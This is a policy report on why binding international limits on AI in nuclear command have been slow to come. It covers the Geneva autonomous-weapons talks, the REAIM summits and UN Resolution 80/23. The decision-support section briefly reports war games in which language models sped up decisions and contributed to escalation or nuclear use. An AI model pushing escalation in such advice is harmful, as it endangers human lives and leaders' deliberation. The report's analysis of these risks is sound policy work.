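# Why binding international limits on AI in nuclear command have been slow to come

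## Nuclear command, where AI enters it, and what a binding limit would be

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, inform its leaders, and pass on and carry out nuclear orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Five are recognized as nuclear-weapon states by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Their command systems differ, and outsiders know little about most of them. The meaning of NC3 also varies. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that in China the term refers mainly to the software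 of command systems, while the US definition covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces.

Most of these governments have said publicly that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. No treaty binds them to this, and none restricts artificial intelligence anywhere else in NC3. The reasons have much to do with what a treaty would have to restrict, since machines have long been part of nuclear command.

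### Fixed rules and trained models

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union automated missile guidance, the logistics of launch orders and, to some extent, early warning (the satellites, radars and analysis used to detect missile launches and judge whether an attack is under way). *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network think tank, counts some of this as AI in a broad sense. The programs were rule-based, meaning that engineers wrote down in advance what the machine should do with each input. A hypothetical rule might raise an alarm when a satellite registers a heat source above a set brightness, for a set number of seconds, on a path that fits a missile. An engineer can read such a rule, test it, and find the line that failed. Rule-based programs do well with predictable inputs and worse in complex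 or uncertain conditions.

In machine learning, developers give a program many examples instead of writing the rules themselves. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, and the finished model then handles new cases. Deep learning, the dominant kind, uses networks with many layers of these numbers. It includes large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. A trained model can pick up patterns that no engineer could have specified, but people have great difficulty working out why it gave a particular output, and it can present a false output as certain.

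The present dispute is mostly about trained models, but older programs complicate it. A treaty against "automation" would outlaw equipment that missile forces have relied on for decades, while negotiators of a treaty against "AI" would have to decide whether a rule-based program counts.

### One alarm, from sensor to launch

When an adversary launches a missile, infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of its engine first, and radars pick it up later in its flight. Software has long processed these signals and passed the results to officers, partly to give leaders more time to deliberate. Machine learning could search far more data for faint or unusual launches, and it could look for launch preparations in satellite images. Hypersonic vehicles add to the interest in machine learning because some analysts doubt that people can process the data on them fast enough.

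Next, somebody has to assess whether the signal is real, what kind of attack it indicates, and where the attack is headed. The system can report an attack that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and reported incoming US missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. According to Saltini, both superpowers came to see that automated warning was prone to false alarms and that people had to verify its data. A trained model could help by combining data from military and civilian sensors and telling one type of attack from another.

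Missile tests and space launches give a model plenty of examples of launches to learn from. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack, and there have been few nuclear crises, so developers would have to rely on synthetic data, or simulated examples, to train a model to recognize an attack. Detecting a launch therefore looks much better suited to machine learning than judging whether the launch is an attack, and better models would not do much to close that gap.

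The assessment then goes to the leader together with advice. Decision support is software that sorts data, estimates what is happening or proposes options to a human decision-maker. The simplest programs only process signals, while others suggest courses of action and targets. Trained models could forecast an opponent's next move from troop movements and supply lines, or evaluate possible responses. Su and colleagues point to several studies and war games in which language models sped up decisions and contributed to escalation or nuclear use. These simulations are a reason for caution about using a language model to advise a president, but they provide little evidence of how a system built and tested for the purpose would behave.

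People still make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president makes it. In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorize use, while a separate executive council supplies it with information. Cold War planners generally thought automating the decision was acceptable only if leaders were physically unable to act, the situation the Soviet Perimeter system was designed for. A trained model could in principle make the decision, but no nuclear-armed government says it wants one to.

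Once the leader has decided, the order must reach the crews through networks that can survive physical attack and hacking. AI could find routes around damaged links and spot intruders. Saltini rates choosing communication paths as a low-risk use, because a glitch there does far less harm than one in strategic advice. She also found Russian experts discussing semi-automatic transmission of launch orders, which goes beyond choosing a path. In the United States, Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, mention work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but they say nuclear operations at the Pentagon are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

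Finally, the crews carry out the order. Electronic locks, called permissive action links, stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right codes, and guidance computers steer the missile after launch. Machine learning could improve target recognition or plot a path around missile defences. It could also steer a nuclear-armed vehicle that travels for long periods without a crew, such as Poseidon, the underwater drone Russia is reportedly developing. In October 2025, Su and colleagues believed that no state was yet operating an autonomous nuclear weapon system.

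### In the loop, on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person approves. Under a definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a human operator must select specific targets and authorize the attack on them, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A system with an officer on the loop would therefore launch missiles if the officer did nothing, whereas one with a president in the loop would wait for the president's approval.

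Both terms apply to a particular action, and handling one alarm involves many actions. A president can be in the loop for the launch even when everything on the screen in front of him has been processed by a trained model. Governments that promise "human control" have mostly not said which of these actions they mean, and their wordings differ.

### Why many governments want a limit

Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, told a forum in New York in November 2026 that the speed of AI could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and leave less room for deliberation and de-escalation (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Defenders of AI in warning systems argue that faster analysis gives leaders more time to think. Both can be true, because the time saved helps only if leaders use it to think, and an adversary who also speeds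 up may cancel the gain.

The time available to decide is already short in some places. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too short for a committee to deliberate, and according to Su and colleagues, the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to automate more of its response. The danger is greater where a state plans to launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles before the attacking warheads land, because a false alarm can then start a war.

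A second concern is that AI could produce wrong outputs. Besides making ordinary errors, a model could be compromised by an attacker who tampers with the data it trains or runs on, and its opacity would make the damage hard to notice. Fausto argued that officials would have to interpret the behaviour of their own machines as well as the intentions of other states, though he conceded that AI might improve situational awareness and identify threats more accurately.

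The person who makes the final decision may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Saltini's project ran two tabletop exercises with experts from the five nuclear-weapon states. Some participants, notably younger ones, were inclined to trust the AI, while many others went back to traditional systems for warning and data analysis. Participants also seemed readier to accept advice that matched what they already believed. Two exercises with invited experts cannot show how a real leader would behave, but they suggest that having a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a leader may defer to the machine or favour advice that confirms their own prejudices.

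### A launch ban and a broad limit

Proposals call for either a launch ban or a broader limit. A launch ban would forbid machines from deciding on or starting the use of nuclear weapons. It would cover the decision itself and any mechanism that would trigger a launch without a decision, but it would not restrict AI in warning or advice. A broad limit would also restrict AI in warning, assessment, planning or advice.

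In 2023, members of the US Congress proposed a narrow limit in national law, a bill that would have barred the use of government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. They add that it might have to cover every platform able to carry nuclear weapons, since a state could otherwise evade it by calling a system conventional. Saltini recommends a broad limit, in which the five nuclear-weapon states would agree to a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3, with a scoring system to decide which models are high-risk. The score would have to reflect the type of model, its function and how much supervision it gets, so the same software might pass in a communications network and fail in a warning centre.

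Some people who favour a launch ban reject a broad limit. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department and later at the White House, supports keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president. But in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast transcript, he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection. A government that wants better missile warning therefore has a reason to refuse a broad limit, but that reason does not apply to a launch ban. A launch ban may also be easier to accept because it would forbid something that no government admits to wanting.

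In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. "Informing" suggests earlier steps such as warning and advice, so the promise goes further than a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. It still allows AI in those steps as long as humans stay in control of them, but the three governments have not said what that control requires.

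### What each form of commitment obliges a state to do

A state can bind itself loosely or tightly to either kind of limit. The loosest form is a unilateral policy. The Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026, but no other state could legally require it to do so. Congress also put a version into a statute for fiscal year 2025, under which AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The statute is law inside the United States, but other countries cannot enforce it, and Congress can repeal it.

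In a joint statement, two or more governments make the same promise. Breaking that promise may embarrass a government more than changing a national policy would, but the statement normally creates no legal duty. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, says the US and Chinese readouts of a 2024 meeting contained the same sentence, but he would not call it an agreement.

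A United Nations General Assembly resolution records what a majority of states want. Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition* explains that such resolutions are generally not legally binding, though they can help to establish norms and prepare negotiations. Strong wording does not make them binding. Resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, "demands" human control and oversight in its first paragraph. The Assembly passed it on 1 December 2025, according to Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026).

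A "binding limit" normally means a treaty, which creates an obligation under international law. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such obligations in 1972, to prevent incidents at sea, and in 1989, to prevent dangerous military activities. If a party breaks a treaty, the others have a legal ground for complaint, but the treaty may not provide for inspections that would detect the breach. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, so a limit on AI would not restrict the command systems of nuclear-armed states that stayed out. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is in force, but no nuclear-armed state is a party, and India told a UN committee in October 2026 that the treaty creates no obligations for India, as reported in The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*.

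### The position in December 2026

There is no binding international limit on AI in nuclear command, whether a launch ban or a broader limit. The non-binding commitments include the British, French and US promise of 2022, the US and British national policies, the US-China statement of November 2024, Resolution 80/23, and the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed. China published a more general commitment to human control of weapon systems in November 2025, Russia affirmed the decisive role of human judgement in its report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, and India has stated the principle twice this year. In a July 2026 survey, the Arms Control Association listed no statement by Israel or North Korea and found no agreed definitions or constraints on how states may use AI in nuclear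 operations. The latest addition is an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The wording is that of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and it covers military AI in general. Two days later, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a pledge to keep talking but no commitment to binding rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

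## The words "human control" and the Geneva dispute over autonomy

### One sentence and its later versions

Much of the wording that governments now use about AI in nuclear command comes from a 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The promise appears in their working paper for the NPT Review Conference, dated 29 July. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) points out that in the same paper the three governments also promised procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. Diplomats have hardly used this second promise since, and it does not mention AI, but it may be more relevant to fast machines than the first.

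Three months later the Biden administration put its own version into the Nuclear Posture Review. *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (Greene, 2023) quotes the sentence, which keeps the phrase about actions "critical to informing and executing" but differs in two ways. It covers the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it applies to ending a nuclear exchange as well as starting one. It also replaces "control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", which is much stricter if it means that a human must approve each critical step rather than just be involved in it. The US government has never published a list of the critical steps, so outsiders can't tell whether it meant the stricter requirement.

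In February 2023 the United States tried to extend the formula to other countries. At a summit in The Hague on military AI, the State Department presented a political declaration, a non-binding set of principles that other governments could endorse. The draft contained the formula almost word for word, with "States should" in place of the three governments' own promise. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated this sentence as a central proposal of the document. The revised declaration that the State Department opened for endorsement in November 2023 did not include it.

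There are two accounts of the omission. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, said at the launch that consultations with allies had shown the subject to need "much more discussion". In their October 2025 study, Su and colleagues trace the omission to officials from states without nuclear weapons, who questioned the principle itself. They worried privately that a rule about humans controlling nuclear use might make it look legitimate for humans to decide on nuclear use. The two accounts are compatible, since many US allies have no nuclear weapons. If the second is right, governments that dislike nuclear weapons helped to remove the only nuclear restraint in the document. Their worry has some basis, because a sentence about how to take a decision properly does suggest that there is a proper way to take it. But the drafters could have addressed it by stating that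 nothing in the text endorses nuclear use, so it seems a poor reason to leave the sentence out altogether.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements of the declaration on 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The total had reached 58 a year later. It is unclear whether the deletion led to any of these endorsements.

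The three-state formula reappeared in September 2024, in paragraph 5 of the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action". The summit was the second in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which began in The Hague. Sixty of the roughly 100 countries present adopted the blueprint at the summit, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Most of the 60 have no nuclear weapons, so the objection that had defeated the clause ten months earlier was evidently not universal. Pakistan also endorsed the blueprint and became the first nuclear-armed state outside the original three to accept the formula.

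China attended but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", a phrase without the words "informing and executing". China may have rejected the broader formula and accepted the narrower one, but the blueprint covered many other matters, and Beijing could have declined to endorse it for reasons unrelated to paragraph 5.

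At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the formula disappeared again. None of the 28 paragraphs in the outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), contains the word "nuclear". In paragraph 12, which comes closest, the signatories agree that AI-enabled decision support should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should be appropriate to the context, the function, the technology, the training and fatigue of the people, and the risks and benefits. A defence ministry could use that list to justify nearly any arrangement. The signatories describe the document as building on the Seoul blueprint, so they omitted the nuclear sentence without withdrawing it.

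Support also shrank. The two earlier summit documents had drawn more than 50 and more than 60 endorsements, according to an analysis by the Singapore school RSIS (2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries at this summit signed at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. By July the list in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45, including France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, China, Russia or India. The RSIS analysis described the prospect of a fourth summit as uncertain. The formula's main author had thus left the forum that did most to spread it.

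### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

None of these documents explains what "human control" consists of. The longest attempt to work that out concerns conventional weapons. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that attack by themselves, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol there would probably not cover nuclear command, because the treaty deals with conventional weapons and because software that rates an attack or ranks options does not itself attack anything. But most of the vocabulary of the nuclear debate comes from the Geneva talks, as do the disputes over what the words mean.

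In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This broad definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks whether a human keeps significant control over two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them. Under either approach, a weapon need not use AI to count as autonomous. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who switches on such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where.

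The Americans and the Red Cross therefore mean much the same class of weapons but want to do opposite things about it. The Pentagon's directive permits such weapons as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries them, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

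In a 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, and cannot be stopped once it has started. It also kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expect. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting weapons with these features as "unacceptable" and treating other autonomous weapons as acceptable if they stay under human control.

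A hypothetical drone searches a stretch of front for six hours, attacks any tank it finds without human approval, and turns back if its crew sends an abort code. It is an autonomous weapon under the US definition, and the Red Cross would also count it as one. Under the Chinese list it is not an unacceptable one, because its crew can stop it, it attacks only tanks, and its software does not change in flight. A weapon must meet all five conditions on that list to be unacceptable, so each added condition can only narrow the forbidden class, and five leave hardly anything in it. Armies already have their own reasons not to buy a weapon that they cannot switch off and that attacks regardless of the target, so a ban on such weapons would require its signatories to give up almost nothing.

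China could reply that banning only the worst case still sets a limit, and that military software that learns in the field may one day make the fifth condition less far-fetched. Those points are fair, but such a ban becomes a problem when a government signs it and then describes it as a ban on autonomous weapons in general.

A launch ban could fail in the same way. Suppose nuclear-armed states prohibited any system that detects an attack, decides to retaliate and fires, with no human taking part at any stage. That ban would have allowed even the Soviet Perimeter system. By Greene's account, a person switched Perimeter on, and if the leadership did not answer, the system left the launch to a designated official.

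### How the Geneva text took shape

From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on "elements" of a possible instrument. The group's mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years and spent a surprising share of that time on single words.

One of these was "identify". An earlier draft covered systems that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues of that session. By December 2025 the wording had become "identify, select, and engage", according to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). If a weapon must do all three things alone to count, a system might fall outside the definition when an analyst first identifies the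 possible targets and the machine then chooses among them and fires. As with the Chinese list, adding a condition makes the class of weapons covered slightly smaller.

In September 2026 the chair gave the definition, which the group calls a "characterization", a broader reading. Hours before the group adopted its report, he told delegations how to understand the text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole paragraph, that the weapon's purpose or primary function does not matter, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals to make it matter. An air-defence gun with an automatic mode would presumably count when an army used it, even if its makers intended the crew to fire by hand on most days. He also said that an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets" applies when the people planning the attack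 have picked out a particular formation themselves. If they have only named a category, such as tanks, and the machine finds the members, the definition still covers the weapon, and so it covers the six-hour drone.

In return, the group made concessions on the requirements that the definition would trigger. The July draft had required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the Red Cross had urged governments to keep all four requirements. The final version drops them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, and every branch of international law except the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. In den Bosch said afterwards that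 the report still requires that people can understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is weaker than requiring the weapons themselves to be explainable.

The word "control" survived in the text, but several governments read it as requiring little. In March the draft had asked for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye stated for the record that references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase, and that a machine may act by itself within mission parameters that a human authorized beforehand. A week later Russia told the preparatory committee for the review conference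 that human control matters but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. At the same meeting Austria, which had accepted the same report as the other three governments, insisted that humans must always remain in control.

The Turkish reading of "human control" is reasonable for a drone that has to fly itself home, but it would be alarming in nuclear command. A leader who approved the parameters of an automatic retaliation system and switched it on in the morning could claim to have exercised human control over whatever it did that night. Nobody in Geneva proposed applying this reading to nuclear weapons, but the phrase "human control" alone does not exclude it.

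### The November review conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that governments open negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a firm objection from any one of its 128 parties would have been enough to block the proposal. Ukraine's LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reported in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) that Russia actively obstructed tougher limits and dragged out the talks, which ran through the night into 21 November.

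The parties did agree on a two-year mandate for an expert group to write an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said states would decide at the end of the process whether to choose a binding text, a non-binding one or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross called the mandate a missed opportunity and reminded governments that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

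Both assessments are defensible. After more than ten years of discussion, the parties have agreed for the first time to draft something. But the governments that opposed a binding instrument in November will have the same veto in 2028. The order of events also matters for the nuclear debate. The group agreed on a working definition in September. Russia then said it saw no convincing argument for any additional prohibition or restriction, and the objections to binding rules were still there in November. A better term would therefore not have met Russia's complaint, which was not chiefly about unclear wording.

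### One alarm under four wordings

A hypothetical case best shows how much the choice of words matters in nuclear command. A model combines satellite and radar data, rates an attack as 97% likely and ranks three responses. The president reads the result and approves one of the responses four minutes after the alarm.

The phrase Biden and Xi used, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", allows this because the president decided and could have refused. It sets no minimum time for the decision and no condition on what the president has to know. Four minutes with a machine's ranking is therefore enough to satisfy it, though arguably that is little control, especially if all three responses are strikes and waiting is not listed. The phrase also doesn't restrict the fusing, rating or ranking, since all of these come before the decision.

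The three-state formula also covers earlier steps, those that inform the decision. A 97% rating sent to a president is almost certainly critical to informing a decision, so humans must have "control and involvement" there too. Whether they do depends on who stands between the sensors and the president, which the example doesn't specify. If officers compare the model's output with the raw radar tracks and can hold it back, a government could reasonably claim to comply. If the result appears on the president's screen without human review, a plain reading of the formula would forbid that. Even then, the government could argue that the model was only one of several sources and therefore not "critical", or that engineers and commanders exercised control when they tested the system and set its thresholds. The promise of "sufficient time" in the same 2022 paper might be harder to evade, but the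 three governments didn't specify how much time is sufficient.

The third wording, "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications, is close to that of the 2025 UN resolution, which no nuclear-armed state voted for. It applies to the systems themselves, so a state could not exempt a model by calling it non-critical, and even software that routes messages would need a human overseer. But it may be easier to satisfy in another way, because "oversight" suggests someone who watches and can step in (a human on the loop), whereas "involvement" suggests that the person takes part. A single officer who monitors the model and can suspend it with a button might be enough for oversight, but an arrangement without such an officer is forbidden.

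Last, suppose states agree that AI must not autonomously initiate nuclear decisions. The natural reading is that AI must not make such a decision, or set it in motion, without a human, so the president's approval makes the example acceptable. But the president was considering nuclear use only because of the model's warning, so in a literal sense the model did initiate the decision. This literal reading would also prohibit the partly automatic warning systems of the Cold War. Negotiators are unlikely to intend that, but a government might use this reading to accuse a rival of a breach.

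| Wording | Officers check the model's output first | The output goes straight to the president |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over "the decision to use" | Allows | Allows |
| Three-state formula | Allows, if checking amounts to control | Forbids on a plain reading, with two ways out |
| "Human control and oversight" over NC3 | Allows | Forbids, unless someone else can watch and intervene |
| No autonomous initiation of decisions | Allows | Open, and depends on what "initiate" means |

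None of the four wordings clearly forbids the case as first described, with nothing known about the officers. The definition of control matters more for some wordings than for others, because only the middle two in the table require a government to do anything about the officers. What those two require depends on the meaning of "control", which nobody has defined.

A person can hardly control a process if they misread its main output, and the 97% is easy to misread. It could mean that there is a 97% chance of an attack, or that the model catches 97% of attacks in tests. Suppose it does catch 97% of real attacks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless events, and that one suspicious event in 10,000 is a real attack. Out of a million suspicious events, the model would flag 97 of the 100 real attacks and 29,997 of the 999,900 harmless events. The chance that a given alarm is real would then be 97 in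 30,094, or about 0.3%. These inputs are invented, and real warning systems lower the risk by requiring several sensors to agree. But developers could test the model only on simulated attacks, and a president with four minutes to decide has no time to ask what the percentage means.

The Geneva talks offer some material for a better test. A 2024 report by the UN secretary-general on states' views of autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarize, lists what the humans in charge should have. They need enough information about the system's capabilities and the situation. They must also be able to exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks, targets, duration and area of use, change its objectives, and interrupt it or switch it off. By that standard, the president in the example probably has the power to interrupt the system but probably lacks the information. An official could at least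 check these items one by one, which isn't possible with the phrase "human control".

### Agreeing definitions first, or leaving them vague

Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in 2026 for starting with a shared definition. He warned that identical words can cover different degrees of autonomy. For example, two governments could both promise human control while one has a room full of officers checking the model and the other has nobody. The promise would then restrain less than it seems to. The first government may also assume the second has checks like its own, and in a crisis expect caution that the other side's system does not provide. A shared definition would reduce that risk even without a treaty. A treaty would also need one, because a state cannot accuse another of a breach if the two never agreed on what would count as one.

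Su and colleagues reach a similar view. They expect the debate to keep delaying the development of norms unless states clarify their positions on terms such as "human in the loop" and "human control". They suggest discussing human control in nuclear settings separately from the Geneva process and by function, such as warning or targeting. That seems sensible, because governments already apply different standards to nuclear and conventional weapons. The United States promises a human in the loop for nuclear use but speaks of appropriate human judgement for conventional weapons, arguing that an operator cannot stay in constant contact with a weapon until impact.

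There is a case for vague wording, though governments seldom make it in public. A broad phrase lets states agree on a principle while they still disagree about its application, and critics can then ask them in public how they apply it. Precise terms give delegations more words to object to, as the months spent on "identify" show. Türkiye joined the September consensus only with its own understanding of "control" on the record, and it might well have blocked a text that spelled out the opposite. Precision is even harder in the nuclear field, because a government negotiating over which steps a human must approve would have to reveal something about which steps its machines now perform. Few would want to do that, and a phrase like "the decision to use" lets them avoid it.

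Which case is stronger depends on the limit governments want to write. Vagueness does fairly little harm in a launch ban. People broadly understand what it means for a president rather than a machine to decide, and the unclear cases, such as a leader who authorizes an automatic launch in advance, are few enough to settle with an extra sentence. But a broad limit consists entirely of rules about which steps of warning and advice need a human and what that human must be able to do, so a vague version would leave each government to decide for itself what it had promised. Jiang's order of work is right for the broad limit, but it could give governments a reason to put off a launch ban, since the Geneva group needed three years to characterize one class of weapon and its members still disagree about what controlling it involves.

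## The 2025 UN resolution and why no nuclear-armed state voted for it

In the autumn of 2025, Mexico put a draft resolution on human control of nuclear command to the United Nations General Assembly. It was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Mexico had been consulting other governments since July, and its draft asked for little. Its delegate said on 30 October that the draft had no budget implications and proposed no new mechanism or process, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The Assembly passed the draft on 1 December as Resolution 80/23. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although most say that humans must decide on nuclear use, and three had promised more than that in 2022.

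### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), as adopted, is two pages long and has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The word "including" means the demand covers every command system, with or without AI, so a government can't avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI. But the Assembly demands only that states *maintain* control, which implies that they already have it. A government satisfied with its present arrangements therefore has nothing to change, and critics would struggle to prove it wrong because the Assembly defined neither "control" nor "oversight".

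In the second paragraph, the Assembly goes further, urging "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish policies and doctrines on AI in their command systems. These should affirm that the systems will stay under human control and oversight and will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, which is the closest the resolution comes to a launch ban. Governments should also "operationalize" these commitments, which presumably means turning them into procedures, though the Assembly doesn't explain the word. It also asks them to inform relevant forums of what they have done, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

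A government that wants to tell those forums nothing can argue that reporting is voluntary, or that it may withhold anything that would harm its security. On a plain reading, though, the request to publish a policy has no such security exception. A single published sentence might satisfy that request. But if "operationalizing" means that the doctrine must also describe procedures, a government would have to reveal something about how its command system works.

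It is also unclear which states should publish. If "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five recognized by the NPT, the paragraph leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel and North Korea have made no known promise of human control. India could hardly object to being included, because its delegate called it a responsible nuclear-weapon state in the same week's debate.

In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses the need for common understandings, confidence-building measures and "other appropriate measures", which governments are to develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. It does not call for negotiations on a treaty. The fourth paragraph puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the next session. Only this paragraph is certain to have an effect, because the Assembly controls its own agenda, while the other three paragraphs are recommendations.

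The preamble has no operative force, but several governments objected to it. Its sixth paragraph lists technical weaknesses of AI, including malfunction, intrusion and "hallucinations" (false outputs presented as fact), that could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorized nuclear use. The ninth mentions opportunities. Between those paragraphs, the Assembly takes note of promises that governments had already made. It attributes the 2024 statement on "the decision to use nuclear weapons" to China and the United States, and the three-state formula to France and the United Kingdom. The text doesn't explain why the United States, the third party to that formula, isn't credited with it too. The drafters may have doubted that the Trump administration still held to it.

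### The two votes

All member states sit on the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. It approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. US allies such as Japan also abstained, but Australia, an equally close ally, voted in favour.

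Western nuclear powers vote against many disarmament resolutions, so a "no" from them may mean little. Comparing this vote with others from the same session helps to show what was unusual about it. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will collected those votes in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

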